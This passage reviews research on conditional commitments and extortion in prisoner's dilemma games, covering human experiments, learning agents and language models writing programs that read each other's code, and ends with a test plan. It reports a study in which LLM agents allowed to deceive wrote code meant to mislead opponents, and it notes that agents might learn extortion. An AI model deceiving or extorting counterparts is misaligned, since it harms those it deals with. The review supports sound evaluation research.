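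### Paying the other player to cooperate

In 1994, the economist Hal Varian proposed a simple way to use contract offers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player first makes a binding promise to pay the other a certain amount for cooperating. Both players see the promises before they act. Players cannot promise payments that depend on their own actions, so they cannot make the offers that undermine cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's theory.

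In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) tested this procedure on prisoner's dilemmas in which the two players had different payoffs. They explain that any payments that can support cooperation in these games turn them into coordination games, where each player does best by matching the other's choice.

A variant of A and B's game shows how this happens. The variant has no Harm option, and a player who shares alone gets −$1 instead of $0. Each player promises the other $2.50 for sharing. If A expects B to share, she gets $5 by sharing and $4.50 by keeping. If she expects him to keep, she gets $1.50 by sharing and $2 by keeping. The payments remove the temptation to keep when the other player shares, but each player still has to trust that the other will share.

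The promises also affect how the money is divided. If A promises $2.90 and B promises $2.10, each still wants to share if the other does, but A ends up with $4.20 and B with $5.80. Each player therefore has a reason to promise only just enough to make the other willing to share.

Binding payments made cooperation more common in this experiment and in an earlier one that James Andreoni and Varian published in 1999, but many people in both still didn't cooperate. The results are encouraging for this procedure, but they don't show what people would do if they could make any offer they liked.

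### Extortion by a computer program

Experiments on extortion usually use the strategies that Press and Dyson discovered, which guarantee one player a fixed multiple of the other's gains. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program. Each side earned 30 euro cents a round if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator nothing.

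The students did not know that they were facing a program or how long the game would last. Two of the programs were extortionate, and the other two were generous, meaning that their expected earnings never exceeded the student's. Always cooperating maximized a student's expected earnings against each of the four programs.

The stronger extortionate program, with an extortion factor of 3, earned more than the students it played but less than the more generous program. It averaged 19.2 cents a round and the students about 13, though it could have earned about 37 cents a round from a student who always cooperated. The more generous program averaged 23.7 cents and its partners about 28.

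The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing generous ones. Cooperating ten percentage points less often against the stronger extortionate program cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

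More than half of the students said a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Some may not have had time to learn that cooperation benefited them. But the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, so slow learning probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* repeated the experiment with 256 students, using the stronger extortionate program and the more generous one. The students played either 60 or 500 rounds, and only half of them knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only in the 500-round games with students who knew. In those games, extortion averaged 2.94 points and generosity 2.26, while constant mutual cooperation earns 3. In the last 60 rounds, extortion averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

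Neither change was enough by itself. When the students knew they were playing a computer but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When they did not know, the generous program earned more, and its lead was larger in the long game than in the short one.

People seem to give in to extortion more readily once they believe they cannot change or punish it. This is worrying for conditional commitments, because when everyone can read a program, they can see from the start that it is fixed. The students in the experiment had to discover that the strategy was fixed, so the experiment does not show whether people who already knew this would give in after fewer rounds.

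### Extortion by other people

People extort less consistently than programs, but some do extort when they have a reason to. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), students played 49 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each other. They cooperated 55% of the time, and none appeared to use extortion. In other groups, one or both players could earn a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of their partner. These groups cooperated only 35% of the time, and both players defected in about 45% of rounds, compared with 24% in the groups without a bonus.

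The players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than the generous players in the groups without a bonus. They earned more in total only because of the €10 bonus, which was nearly as much as an average player without a bonus earned in the whole game. These extortionate players did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. A developer who rewards an AI agent for beating its opponents, instead of for its own payoff, might create the same problem.

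Unequal power can make extortion profitable without any bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) formed groups in which one player played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others. In 29 of the 46 groups, this player could replace one partner every ten rounds with someone who was waiting and earning nothing.

The researchers counted a player as an extortioner if she cooperated clearly less than her partners but still made it worthwhile for them to cooperate. Of the 29 players who could replace a partner, 13 were extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who could not.

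| Player with the power to replace | Powerful player's earnings per game round | Partner's earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extorts | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents | 43.2 cents |
| Does not extort | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents | 44.2 cents |

Extortion greatly changed how players split the money but had almost no effect on the total, which could have reached 60 cents. The comparison is imperfect because players chose whether to extort, and some may have done so because their partners were unusually willing to cooperate. Still, the few partners who resisted usually lost their places soon afterwards.

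A partner who was replaced got nothing, which is worse than the 10 cents from mutual defection. In this respect, replacement resembles A's Harm. But replacing a partner cost the powerful player little or nothing, so the experiment does not show how often people would carry out a threat that was expensive for them.

Whether other people can see a player's strategy also matters. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a game in which only player 2 can earn more than the 4 points he gets from mutual cooperation. To do so, he must sometimes defect but cooperate often enough that player 1 still prefers to cooperate. Player 1 met a different player 2 in each round and saw either his last action or how often he had cooperated so far.

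In another version, player 2 submitted a short program that cooperated with a fixed probability, and player 1 submitted instructions for responding either to that probability or to the action the program produced. When player 1 could respond to the probability, 59% of the people in player 2's role earned more than 4. When people in that role chose their own actions and player 1 could respond to how often they cooperated, 34% did. Nobody earned more than 4 in either version when player 1 could respond only to a single action.

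Many people in player 2's role tried to extort even when it couldn't work. When player 1 could see only a single action, 63% of the player 2s who chose their own actions and 48% of those who submitted programs cooperated often but not always. Player 1 cannot tell from one defection whether player 2's strategy is still worth cooperating with, but she can if she sees player 2's program.

People may also prefer to leave extortion to a delegate. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* studied groups that had to reach a shared target through elected representatives. Voters favoured representatives who looked after their own group and left others to make up the missing contributions. Segendorff's model predicts a similar choice, although his voters choose someone who cares less about the shared goal.

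### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), AI agents learn by trial and error to use a simple form of conditional commitment. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals. If any agent declines, all are free to choose any action.

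Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and that both players prefer it to the other equilibria. Each agent tries to maximise its own long-term reward and considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. In experiments on several social dilemmas, these agents learned faster and earned more than independent learners, agents that could sign contracts to transfer rewards, and agents with a mediator.

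This arrangement would give A little opportunity to extort B. If he declined her proposal, neither would be bound, and she should learn to avoid Harm. The agents also cannot offer each other payments. In a single round, the only proposal that improves on Keep/Keep for both A and B is Share/Share, so they never have to choose between an even split and a lopsided one.

The training also includes a step meant to steer the agents towards equilibria with higher group welfare. A developer who cared only about one agent's reward might leave this step out, so agents from competing developers may achieve worse results.

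### Language models that write programs

Language models can now write the kind of programs that Tennenholtz described, which read each other before acting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They collected the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

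They then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. The agents wrote new programs in each of ten stages, after seeing their opponent's previous program, and each pair of programs played ten rounds.

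Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to do so with deception allowed wherever it helped. All three groups generally earned the most against the second, cooperative group, but the other two exploited it only moderately. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code meant to mislead its reader, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

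Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. So a scheme that encourages cooperation in one symmetric game may not do so in another.

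It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code far less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that respond to past moves, like tit for tat. These strategies can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without any visible commitment, so a one-round game would be a better test.

Lin and colleagues also had language models revise their programs in response to each other's code. Their method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but these don't test how agents handle a serious conflict over how to divide the gains. The models in both studies are well behind current ones. Newer models would probably understand the code better, but they might also be better at writing programs that extort others.

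### Which program equilibrium a population reaches

Even in a small collection of programs, cooperation is only one of several possible equilibria. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied eight programs for a prisoner's dilemma that is played once. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points of the full set of equilibria, in three separate groups:

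| Group | How often both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Always | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 11 times out of 18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | Never | 0 |

One of the eight programs defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and in each of these equilibria both players use it at least one time in nine.

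To see which group a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics, in which a program becomes more common if it earns more than average. Every simulation from a random starting mix ended in full cooperation. The proof-seeking program was sometimes the only survivor, but in most simulations it survived alongside a program that always cooperates and a version of tit for tat, because all three cooperate with one another and earn the same.

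The result changed little with other collections of programs. Two of three alternatives also led to full cooperation in every simulation, and the third did so in 97.5% of them. Some outcomes among the original eight programs depend on an unsolved question about the length of mathematical proofs. Assuming the opposite answer lowered the share of simulations that reached full cooperation to 95.9%.

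This is good evidence that evolution can favour an efficient equilibrium over an inefficient one in such a game. It is much weaker evidence about choosing between efficient outcomes that favour different players. Each of the three groups gives both players the same payoff, so everyone ranks the groups in the same order. The programs can also only cooperate or defect, so they can't offer a payment or demand $7 of the $10.

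### A test plan for a new scheme

Tests of a new scheme should include at least three games. The first, a one-round prisoner's dilemma with equal payoffs, can show whether the agents are able to cooperate at all. The second should have no payments and a frontier with unequal points, such as the one from (0, 6) through (6, 4) to (10, 0), so that the selection rules pick different outcomes. The third should include a harmful option, as in A and B's game with Harm and payments.

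Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) explain in *Welfare Diplomacy* that a test needs efficient outcomes that the players rank differently, because otherwise it cannot show whether agents can compromise or what happens when they don't. They adapted the board game Diplomacy so that countries earn points by holding territory without building armies. The best language models of the time did well against copies of themselves by disarming, but other players could easily exploit them. Tests of a new scheme should therefore also include opponents designed to exploit it, including one that extorts and never backs down.

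In the game with Harm, testers should record efficiency, the division, the threats players make and the threats they carry out. Efficiency is the share of the possible $6 gain over Keep/Keep that the players achieve. Testers can count threats by applying the payoff test to each commitment.

| What happens | Efficiency | A and B get | Threat made? | Threat carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 0% | 2, 2 | No | No |
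| They split evenly without a threat | 100% | 5, 5 | No | No |
| A threatens Harm and B accepts $3 | 100% | 7, 3 | Yes | No |
| A threatens Harm and B refuses | −100% | 1, −3 | Yes | Yes |

An even split and successful extortion can both be efficient, so measuring efficiency alone cannot tell them apart. Counting only the threats that players carry out would be worse, because a scheme whose victims always give in would look safest.

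Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B insists on the egalitarian rule, each with its mixed-equilibrium probability, their demands clash 1.5% of the time. A test would need about 200 independent runs to have a 95% chance of producing at least one clash.

The experiments with people suggest which conditions to vary. Testers should change one at a time:

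- whether players can see each other's full instructions or only their actions
- whether they know that the other's commitment is fixed
- how many rounds they play
- whether one player can exclude the other
- whether anyone earns a bonus for finishing ahead

The agents should also come from different developers. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, report that some AI agents obtain much better deals than others. They also warn that delegating to such agents may destroy the gains from a deal, as it does in Segendorff's model. Testers can check for this by letting both sides see the results, change their agents' instructions and play again.

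Symmetric games can hide several of these failures. The usual selection rules all select the same payoffs when the players are in identical positions, so two agents with incompatible ideas of fairness will seem to agree. Symmetric simulations of evolution can also make extortion look weaker than it is. As extortioners become common in a single population, they meet each other more often and earn only the payoff of mutual defection. This doesn't happen when only one role can extort, because extortioners then never meet each other.

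Even if agents switch roles in an unequal game, their average payoffs can hide unequal splits. An agent that takes nearly $13 as A and is left with almost −$3 as B averages $5, the same as if it had split the money evenly every time. Testers need to report the payoffs for each role separately.
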